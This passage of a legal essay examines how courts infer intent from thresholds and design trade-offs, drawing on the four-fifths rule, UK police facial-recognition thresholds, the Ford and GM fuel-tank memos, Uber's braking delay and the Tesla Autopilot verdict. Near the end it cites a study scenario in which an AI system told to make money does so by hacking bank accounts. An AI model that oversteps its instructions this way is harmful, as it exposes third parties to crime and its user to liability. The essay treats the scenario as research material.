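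Less than a month later, the Court upheld a finding of deliberate school segregation in *Columbus v. Penick*. It accepted that foreseeable effects are relevant evidence of a forbidden purpose, and that a judge may consider whether a school board kept to a policy knowing how it would affect racial balance. The board in Columbus, Ohio, had deliberately kept some schools Black in the 1950s, and its later choices about school sites and attendance zones had predictable racial effects.

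The two decisions are compatible. An official who just wants to reward veterans may well choose the Massachusetts rule, so the rule's unequal effect alone raises the odds of bias only modestly. In Columbus, the board's history made the innocent explanation much less likely.

### Cut-off scores and the four-fifths rule

The impact rule began with Duke Power, a North Carolina power company that had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal ban on job discrimination, took effect, the company began requiring new staff in its better departments to pass two aptitude tests. It set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. White employees it had hired without the tests were doing the work well.

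In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company had begun requiring aptitude tests on the day Title VII took effect. The date looks suspicious, but the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Congress wrote this disparate impact rule into the text of Title VII in 1991.

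A case now has up to three steps. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's need with less impact but that the employer refuses to adopt. Many claims fail early. Ajunwa (2020), in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, notes that claimants struggle to compile the statistics and isolate the practice responsible, and that employers still find business necessity fairly easy to establish.

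For the first step, federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rule of thumb. Agencies generally treat a group's pass rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Suppose the insurer hires investigators with a scored online test, and 60 percent of white applicants pass but only 42 percent of Black applicants do. The ratio is 42 / 60, or 0.70, which is below 0.80. At least 48 percent of Black applicants would have to pass for the insurer to satisfy the rule.

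The ratio depends on the cut-off as well as on the test. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, moving the cut-off gives roughly these results:

| Cut-off | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 40% | 24% | 0.60 |
| As set | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Lower | 80% | 65% | 0.81 |

An employer can therefore meet the rule by lowering the cut-off for everyone, without changing the questions. The 1991 law forbids using a different cut-off for each group.

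The rule is crude because the ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. With 50 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 60 against 42 percent about 7 percent of the time, but with 500 in each group it almost never would. The ratio can also obscure a large difference in failure rates when nearly everyone passes. Boston's police tested officers' hair for cocaine, and over eight years about 1.3 percent of Black officers' tests were positive, against just under 0.3 percent of white officers' tests. The ratio of pass rates was about 0.99, yet Black officers failed more than four times as often. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court held that this was a disparate impact, since chance was a very unlikely explanation.

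### Turning down a fairer alternative

Proof of an alternative can also help a claimant show intent. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court held that if another test would serve the employer's legitimate interest without the same racial effect, that would be evidence that the employer was using its own test as a "pretext" for discrimination.

Suppose a consultant offers the insurer a second test that costs the same and predicts job performance equally well, but that 54 percent of Black applicants pass, compared with 42 percent for the current test. The need to pick good investigators no longer explains why the insurer prefers the current test. Its managers may distrust the consultant or dislike change, so turning the offer down does not prove that they want fewer Black investigators. But the insurer now has to supply another explanation, because a claimant has ruled out the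 most respectable one.

Whether refusing an alternative is evidence of intent depends heavily on the alternative's price. If the fairer test cost $5 million more, refusing it would show only that the insurer valued the improvement at less than $5 million. Like a threshold, that is evidence of the insurer's priorities, but an insurer with no racial motive might make the same choice. In an impact case, refusing an adequate alternative is enough for liability, whatever the reason. When the Boston case returned to the appeals court in 2016, the judges accepted that the hair test served a real need. They sent the case back because a jury could find that the police had refused a workable alternative, which was to give officers who failed the hair test a series of random urine tests.

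Software has made alternatives much easier to find. Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues argue that a company that never looks for a fairer model is therefore probably using one that discriminates more than it needs to, and that the law should require a reasonable search. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas are more cautious, noting that a model that looks fairer on old applications may not be fairer on new ones, and that nobody can efficiently search every possible model. They conclude that a court can't define an adequate alternative by numbers alone and has to ask what was reasonable, but they also give evidence that the limits on searching are weak.

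An insurer's refusal to search for a fairer model is harder to interpret than a refusal to switch to one. Consider four insurers that run the same software with the same cut-off. At the first, nobody thought of searching, so the insurer was at most negligent. At the second, the data team proposed a two-day search and a director turned it down to save money, so she put very little value on fairness. At the third, the director turned the search down because she expected it to find a problem and didn't want a record of it, which comes close to wilful blindness. At the fourth, the team found a fairer model that was just as good and the director kept the old one, which gives the claimant the evidence that the Court described in *Albemarle*.

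### Employers that never check

Ajunwa would let courts go further and infer discriminatory intent when an employer doesn't audit its hiring software for disparate impact and correct what it finds. That failure would be prima facie evidence of intent, meaning it is enough unless the employer rebuts it. She calls this "discrimination per se", after the rule that breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence. The employer could still defend its practice, but it would carry the burden of proof. That seems fair in one respect, because the employer has the data and the rejected applicant doesn't.

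Ajunwa builds on law professor Stephanie Bornstein's argument about "reckless discrimination". Bornstein would hold an employer liable for intentional discrimination if it knows about the risk of bias, has evidence that bias may be affecting its decisions, and does nothing to prevent it. Because this standard requires awareness, it applies more easily to an employer that has read a report of possible bias than to one that never commissioned a report.

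One of Ajunwa's own examples shows the weakness of her proposal. A landlord knew that a building's sewage system kept failing, did not repair it in a reasonable time, and was liable when a tenant's apartment flooded. He deserved to lose, but nobody would say that he wanted the flood. He was negligent, as an employer that doesn't audit usually is. Treating negligence as intent would erase the distinction in *Feeney* between causing a harm and wanting it.

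Developers may also have a respectable reason for not checking for bias. Xiang explains in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that developers can't measure bias between groups unless they know who belongs to which group, and that they rarely collect this data outside fields where the law requires it. Many avoid collecting it because they fear that using race or sex in any way could expose them to a discrimination claim.

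That fear has some basis. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had acted because of race without strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The Court did allow employers to consider racial effects while designing a test. An insurer that compares several models before launch therefore faces much less legal risk than one that discards a ranking after seeing who came top.

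Even so, if only employers who check for unequal effects can get into trouble, employers have a reason not to check, and Ajunwa is right to want to change that. California has taken a milder approach. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have treated anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, along with the quality of the testing, its results and the employer's response. A judge can therefore give some weight to an unexplained failure to test without having to presume that the employer wanted to discriminate.

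### A threshold that British police raised and lowered again

British police forces had someone check their facial recognition software for bias. The software compares an unknown suspect's face with some 19 million photographs taken in custody, and returns a photograph as a possible match only if its similarity score passes a threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. That would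 mean some 10,500 fewer searches with a lead each month, based on the Home Office's figure of about 25,000 searches a month in its *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives test results for the same software at several thresholds. The second column below covers searches for people in the database, and the others cover searches for people who were not in it, so any match is a false positive.

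| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, all searches | Photos of Black women | Photos of white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The harm falls on the people in the database whom the software wrongly picks out, most of whom belong to the same group as the person in the photo. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false positives almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. At 0.70 the ratio is below 5, though far more Black women would come under suspicion, so judging the thresholds by this ratio would make the worst one look the fairest. The four-fifths rule fails in the opposite direction. The 0.80 threshold satisfies the rule if we count the searches that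 correctly returned nobody, because the rates are 90.1 percent for Black women and 99.9 percent for white women, a ratio of 0.90.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold they were using. But the Home Office has said that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches for people in the database. On the laboratory's photographs, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieved that rate.

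On the same photographs, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92 percent of the correct matches, so it is surprising that the police lost three-quarters of their leads. Image quality probably explains much of the difference, since the laboratory mostly used clear pictures and police often have a blurred frame from a security camera. Some of the lost leads must also have been false, but the reported figures don't show how many, so we can't tell whether most of them pointed to suspects or to strangers.

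This record is very strong evidence of knowledge. The chiefs had the test results, ordered a change that worked, and then undid it, writing that it "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but had harmed operations. A court applying *Arlington Heights* would look closely at that sequence. It would also notice how late the data protection regulator learned of the bias. According to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, the Home Office had the first findings in March 2024 and ministers knew by October. Yet the regulator complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (ICO, 2025) that it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

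Purpose would be harder to prove. The forces wanted leads, and they would presumably have welcomed software that produced as many without the bias. On the reported facts, they acted in spite of the unequal errors, so a claimant relying on *Feeney* would probably lose. Captain Cook College had also removed a safeguard after learning what the safeguard did, but it earned fees from the students it was harming, whereas the police gain nothing by investigating the wrong person. A court should still hesitate before rejecting the claim, because the forces seem to have judged the threshold by how many searches returned a face, a measure that counts false matches as successes.

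The police could reply that they did not even accept the harm, because a trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine every possible match. The strength of that reply depends on whether they had good reason in October 2024 to trust those checks. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that in November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches. That finding weakens any later claim to have trusted the reviewers, but it can't show what the chiefs believed two years earlier.

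An impact claim would be much stronger. The unequal effect and the need to identify suspects are both clear, so the claim would depend on whether the police had a less discriminatory alternative. The higher threshold may not qualify, because it lost so many leads, but better software might. The police were using version 5.5 of the program, and its maker told the trade site Biometric Update that several later versions were more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says can run without significant differences between groups. A claimant would want to know when each of these became available, what it would have cost, and who decided to wait.

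British law does allow such a claim. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent, though intent can affect the remedy, because a county court that finds the discrimination unintentional must consider other remedies before it awards damages. Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality in their decisions. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its live facial recognition software was biased. The claimant didn't have to show that the software was biased or that the force intended it to be. The duty therefore achieves most of what Ajunwa wants from an audit rule without any claim about intent.

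European Union law has a similar test for indirect discrimination, but a setting can also help to prove direct discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters more than six metres up in a mainly Roma district, instead of the usual 1.7, to stop tampering. The EU's Court of Justice left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, but told it to consider whether the company had used this height only in Roma districts and whether the company had produced any evidence of the tampering it blamed on the residents.

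### What happens if only intent counts

The disparate impact rule may soon be less useful to American claimants. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The Commission has also deleted its guidance on testing hiring algorithms for adverse impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the provisions on unintended effects in its regulations under Title VI, which bans race discrimination by bodies that receive federal money.

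The order can't repeal a statute, so private individuals can still bring impact claims under Title VII. But the Supreme Court held in 2001 that they can't sue to enforce Title VI's impact regulations. If an American police force that takes Justice Department money lowered a face-matching threshold as the British forces did, a Black woman who was wrongly matched would probably have to prove that the force acted because of race, unless a state law helped her.

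The best-known test of the impact rule for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that scores, sorts, ranks or screens job applicants, and Derek Mobley says it screened him out because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court let his claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over, possibly millions of them, to join the age claim. The judge described the critical issue as whether the system has a disparate impact on applicants over forty, which doesn't depend on Workday's intent.

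That helps the applicants, because it would be hard to say whose intention the settings reflect. Workday developed the system, but some employers can switch its AI features on or off, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). Workday may have known a great deal about how those features affected older people, even if an employer that left them on knew nothing about it.

Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no impact claim. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, though not the one that covers California. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal the point early, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), and the two sides were still exchanging evidence. If Workday wins the argument, the applicants' statistics would become one piece of circumstantial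 evidence in a case about intent. The applicants would also need to show whether Workday had compared results by age, what it found, and whether it rejected a fairer version.

Trump justified the order by arguing that fear of impact claims pushes employers into balancing their workforce by race. Justice Scalia had raised a similar objection in *Ricci*, suggesting that the impact rule conflicts with equal protection. He said the rule might be defended as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but he doubted that this defence worked because an employer who acted in good faith can still lose.

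Scalia had a point, since many employers who lose impact cases probably never wanted to exclude anyone. But the rule does help reveal intent indirectly. Employers validate their tests and compare alternatives partly because they may have to defend an impact claim, and those studies are often the best record of what they knew and rejected. Without that threat, some employers will stop commissioning the studies just when claimants need them most.

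## Product liability: safer designs turned down, and how jurors read trade-offs

In the 1970s and 1980s, American carmakers wrote studies comparing the cost of safer designs with the number of lives those designs would save. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that juries punished the carmakers for these studies, and that fear of such verdicts probably helped end the practice.

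The cases arose under product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. This law would seldom help the insurer's customers, because it mostly covers physical injury and damaged property rather than late payments. But courts applying it regularly judge design choices and, sometimes, the state of mind behind them.

### When a design is defective

A product can have a design defect even if the factory built it as planned. Most American states use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law, which many courts follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

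Judge Learned Hand set out the arithmetic behind this test in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He reasoned that omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a company that sells delivery robots could add a better sensor for $20 per robot. If one robot in 50,000 will otherwise cause a $2 million injury, the expected harm is $40 per robot, and the company should add the sensor. If the figure is one in 200,000, the expected harm is $10, and the company may leave the sensor out.

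Some states use a consumer-expectations test, either alone or alongside another test. A product fails this test if it is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect. The test works well for a car that catches fire after a gentle bump, but badly for how long a self-driving car should wait before braking, because few buyers have any idea what to expect. A company's advertising can, however, raise buyers' expectations.

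A manufacturer that did its best can still lose under either test. Intent matters again when the claimant asks for punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. The claimant must usually show, roughly, that the company consciously disregarded a known danger, which is close to recklessness and well short of purpose. In Florida, the statutory cap on punitive damages depends on the company's state of mind. The cap is generally three times the compensation, or four times if the company acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and its managers knew of the danger. There is no cap if the company specifically intended to harm the claimant.

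### The Ford Pinto memo

The most famous punitive award of this kind concerned the Pinto, a small, cheap car that Ford launched in 1970. In 1972 another car hit the back of a Pinto that had stopped on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. The claimants blamed the design of the fuel filler pipe and the tank's position behind the rear axle. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the jury awarded about $3.1 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced sum in 1981.

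Most people who remember the case remember a 1973 Ford memo that set out the costs and benefits of a change to fuel systems.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.6 million** |
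| Cars changed | 11 million | $11 | $121 million |
| Light trucks changed | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **All costs** | | | **$137.5 million** |

In Hand's terms, the burden was $11 per vehicle and the expected harm was about $4. The memo became notorious as proof that Ford had let customers burn to save $11 a car.

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that this story is largely wrong. As WardsAuto summarises his findings, the memo was about American vehicles in general, dealt with rollovers instead of rear-end collisions, and did not discuss lawsuits. Ford wrote it for federal regulators considering a new safety rule. The table supports him, because Ford never made anything like 11 million Pintos and the Pinto was not a light truck. Ford also wrote the memo after Grimshaw's accident and years after it had designed the car, so it can't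 show what anyone was thinking when they placed the tank.

Schwartz traced the $200,000 value of a life to the regulators' own figure, while Viscusi says Ford took it from typical court awards. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since the regulators' 1972 estimate of $200,725 consisted mostly of lost earnings, which is also what courts mainly compensated. Whichever account is right, the result depended on this value. If we keep every other number in the table, the design change becomes worthwhile once a life is valued at about $690,000, and economists now use values in the millions.

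None of this clears Ford. The evidence in *Grimshaw* included crash tests in which fuel leaked at around 20 miles per hour, and several possible fixes costing a few dollars each. The appeal court thought this was enough for a jury to find conscious disregard. But in 1980 a criminal jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over three other deaths in Indiana. Epstein recounts that the trial was moved some fifty miles because Ford feared local prejudice.

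### What a written trade-off can prove

A later Ford case involved much more damaging documents. Terri Stubblefield died after a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour hit the back of a Ford Mustang II and set it on fire. One internal memo recommended that Ford "defer adoption" of fuel-system safety measures until 1976, to save $20.9 million in design costs. The jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages, and the appeal court described Ford's conduct as a conscious decision to delay safety devices to protect profits.

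Unlike the Pinto memo, this memo was about the decision the claimant was complaining of, and it recommended what Ford then did. It is strong evidence that Ford knew of a safer option and delayed it to save money. But it doesn't prove that causing fires was Ford's purpose, because Ford gained nothing from them and would have preferred that no Mustang burned. A memo like this proves that the company knew of the risk and shows how much it was willing to spend to reduce it. A jury can then decide whether that amount was so low that it showed conscious disregard.

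In a 1973 memo, General Motors engineer Edward Ivey valued a life at $200,000 and calculated that preventing every fuel-fed fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard that moving the fuel tank of a Chevrolet Malibu would have cost $8.59, and awarded six burned people $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

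Viscusi reruns the calculation with the $7 million per life that economists were using by the time of the trial. The benefit rises to $77 per car, so GM should plainly have moved the tank. On this view, GM's mistake was putting too low a price on a life, and the juror was wrong to object to pricing a life at all. Any carmaker that leaves out a safety feature has set a limit on what it will spend to save a life, even if nobody has calculated it.

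### Viscusi's mock jurors

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how people react to such calculations by giving accident cases to almost 500 jury-eligible adults. In the main version, a carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system for $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in all. It did not make the change, and people died. Participants were told that courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since fixed the design. They then read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award any. A follow-up experiment tested two more versions of the case.

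| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis explained as part of a wider safety programme | 76% | $1 million |

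The third row is the most surprising, because the company received the largest punishment even though it was not negligent under Hand's formula. At the regulator's figure, the expected harm was $300 per vehicle, less than the $400 cost of the change. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million served as an anchor, a number that people felt their award had to exceed.

The increase from the first row to the second is easier to defend. In the first version, the company thought there might be some risk but did not believe it was significant. In the second, it had counted the expected deaths. Punitive damages are supposed to depend on state of mind, so some of what looks like prejudice against analysis may be a fair response to greater knowledge. Greater knowledge can't explain the next increase, from $3.5 million to $10 million, because both of those companies knew the same thing and the second valued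 life more highly.

MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, doubts another of Viscusi's explanations, hindsight bias (the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was). Everyone in the experiment knew that people had died, so hindsight can't easily explain why the versions produced different awards. MacCoun suggests that some jurors may reject the values behind cost-benefit analysis, which would be a moral disagreement rather than a mistake. He also notes that the research tested individuals, whereas real jurors deliberate together, which may reduce some biases. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, accuses the wider research programme on punitive damages of "overreaching".

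The dollar amounts therefore shouldn't be taken as forecasts of real verdicts. But in the last row of the table, the extra punishment disappeared when the company explained that similar studies had led it to strengthen doors and add stability controls. This suggests an insurer that has to explain its fraud threshold would probably do better to produce the whole series of decisions than only the page that states the threshold.

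### The chairman who didn't care

Jurors may also disagree with lawyers about what "intentionally" means. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story in which a vice-president tells the company chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. Half the participants read a version with "help" in place of "harm".

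Of the participants who read about harm, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 percent of those who read about help said he had not helped it intentionally. His attitude was the same in both stories, and only the side effect differed. A second experiment, about an army lieutenant and his soldiers, gave similar results. Across both experiments, participants rated the blame deserved by the harmful characters at an average of 4.8 out of 6, and the praise deserved by the helpful ones at 1.4.

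Knobe's result has held up well in repeat experiments. A large international project found a slightly stronger effect than Knobe had, according to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, which tracks such experiments. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In that sample, 90.5 percent called the harm intentional and 7.5 percent called the help intentional. The main exception is *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, in which Rasouli Manesh found no such effect among 416 Iranian students. Only 26 students read each of the 16 stories, but that should have been enough to show a gap as wide as the German one, so the effect may depend on the story or the country.

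The insurer's position resembles the chairman's. If a lawyer asks jurors whether it "intentionally" froze honest claims, most may say yes because it knew about the harm and went ahead, even if they think it was only trying to stop fraud. They needn't be confused, since philosophers also disagree about whether a person can bring about a side effect intentionally. But their answer wouldn't establish purpose. A judge who needs a finding about purpose should ask jurors whether the insurer wanted honest claims frozen, as an end or as a means, without using the word "intentionally".

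Using software to look for intent wouldn't remove the problem. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that language models can show the same asymmetry, and that fine-tuning, which is further training after the initial training, made it stronger in every model tested. A law firm that used such a model to search emails for signs of intent could introduce the bias without noticing.

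People may also blame the machine. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. The user hadn't asked for hacking, and the story left out the developer, so the result doesn't show how jurors would treat a company that chose a harmful threshold. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) is more useful here because it asked separately about a hiring system, its developer and the company that used it.

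### Does punishing candour reward ignorance?

If a written trade-off makes punishment heavier, a company has a reason not to write one. Viscusi thinks this is roughly what happened at GM. A faulty ignition switch in some of its small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the power and sometimes disabling the airbags. GM estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, but did not begin one until 2014. It initially attributed 13 deaths to the fault. At the $9.1 million per life the US transport department then used, preventing those deaths alone would have been worth $118 million.

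Viscusi found no sign that GM ever made that comparison. He did find guidance telling staff to avoid "judgment words" in reports, including "defect", "safety", "problem" and "deathtrap". Staff classed the switch as a matter of customer "convenience". Viscusi admits that nobody has proved that earlier verdicts caused this culture, but the guidance reads as if its writers were worried about lawsuits.

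Deliberately failing to measure is blameworthy too. It may amount to wilful blindness, and a list of banned words is good evidence that a company was avoiding the facts. GM's silence did not protect it for long. In 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over the switch. In Viscusi's own experiment, 85 percent of the mock jurors wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis.

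This reply is right about companies like GM, which had warnings and played them down. It is weaker for a company that never investigated and had little reason to suspect a problem. That company may be negligent, but a claimant will struggle to prove conscious disregard, so ignorance still gives it some legal protection. In the experiment, the median award was also much lower against the company that had done no analysis.

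Viscusi would solve this with a safe harbour. Claimants could not introduce a company's study at trial, though the company could, if the study followed the regulator's method, used the regulator's value for a life and found that a safety feature wasn't worth its cost. If the study favoured the feature and the company left it out anyway, the study would get no protection. This would encourage companies to use the regulator's value for a life, but that value is only one of the inputs. The company also estimates how many people will die, and a low estimate could protect a bad design. It would be safer to let jurors see the study and tell them that doing such a study is not itself a sign of malice.

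### Uber's one-second delay

Software contains many trade-offs of this kind, often with no memo recording them. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024) argue in *Deconstructing Design Decisions* that judges tend to accept technology as they find it, but readily ask in product liability cases what a designer could and should have done differently. A fatal crash in Arizona shows how much such an inquiry can find.

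On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

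The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then did nothing for one second, because Uber had programmed a delay, which the company called "action suppression". The software often raised false alarms, and Uber didn't want the car to brake or swerve violently at each one. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. But the system didn't warn the operator until the delay had ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she had been watching a television show on her phone. Another rule allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision altogether, so the car did not brake hard to make the collision less severe.

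Like the insurer's threshold, the delay trades false positives against false negatives. It has an ordinary purpose, and nobody at Uber gained anything from hitting pedestrians. On the evidence in the report, it would be absurd to claim that Uber wanted the harm.

A design-defect claim would have been much stronger, because safer alternatives were available. The system could have sounded its alarm at the start of the delay. The Volvo that Uber converted also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and arranged for Volvo's system to stay on. American courts generally don't admit evidence of such changes to prove a defect, because doing so could discourage companies from making them. But courts may admit it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies that.

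Selbst and colleagues observe that when developers draw a boundary around a system, they also make a claim about who is responsible for what lies outside it. Uber's design left emergencies to the operator. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

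No court ruled on the delay. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. To win punitive damages, the family would have needed to know whether anyone at Uber had estimated how often the delay would make the car brake too late. A written estimate would have badly hurt Uber's defense, but it might also have led Uber to sound the alarm earlier.

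### Tesla and the roads where Autopilot works

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury awarded punitive damages over driver-assistance software. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

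McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The claimants replied that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla's manual told owners to use its automatic steering only on controlled-access highways, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. In 2017, after an earlier death, the safety board had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. GM's rival system, Super Cruise, already worked only on mapped highways.

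In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 percent responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation against Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it.

Jurors did not need a document putting a price on a life to reach that result. They could infer from the official recommendation that Tesla knew of the danger, and from a competitor's action that Tesla could have acted too. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also objected to the use of public claims by its chief executive, Elon Musk, about what Autopilot could do. Those claims were fair evidence of what a buyer would expect from the car, but they are weaker evidence of disregard for safety unless Tesla knew they were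 encouraging drivers to stop watching the road.

Tesla has appealed, and the latest court listing by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, shows the case as pending. In July the Chamber asked the appeal court to reject a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Its argument has limited force against liability, because American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. It is stronger against punishment, because a company that does what most of its competitors do is less obviously ignoring a danger.

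The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed or, failing that, the punitive award limited to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. But Tesla's share is a third of the victims' total losses, and if the court tripled that total instead, the full $200 million punitive award would be well under the limit.

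### The new European rules

European law will soon make claims over software easier, without requiring proof of intent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates, or by missing safety updates, while they control the software. A carmaker that can change a braking delay remotely therefore can't avoid liability for the delay just because it has sold the car.

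The directive also deals with part of the problem of missing evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant documents and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, although the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. This removes much of the advantage of hiding a study, but a company can still benefit from never doing one, because it can disclose only what it has. A similar presumption gives claimants some help when a product breaks mandatory safety rules, which may include duties to test it.

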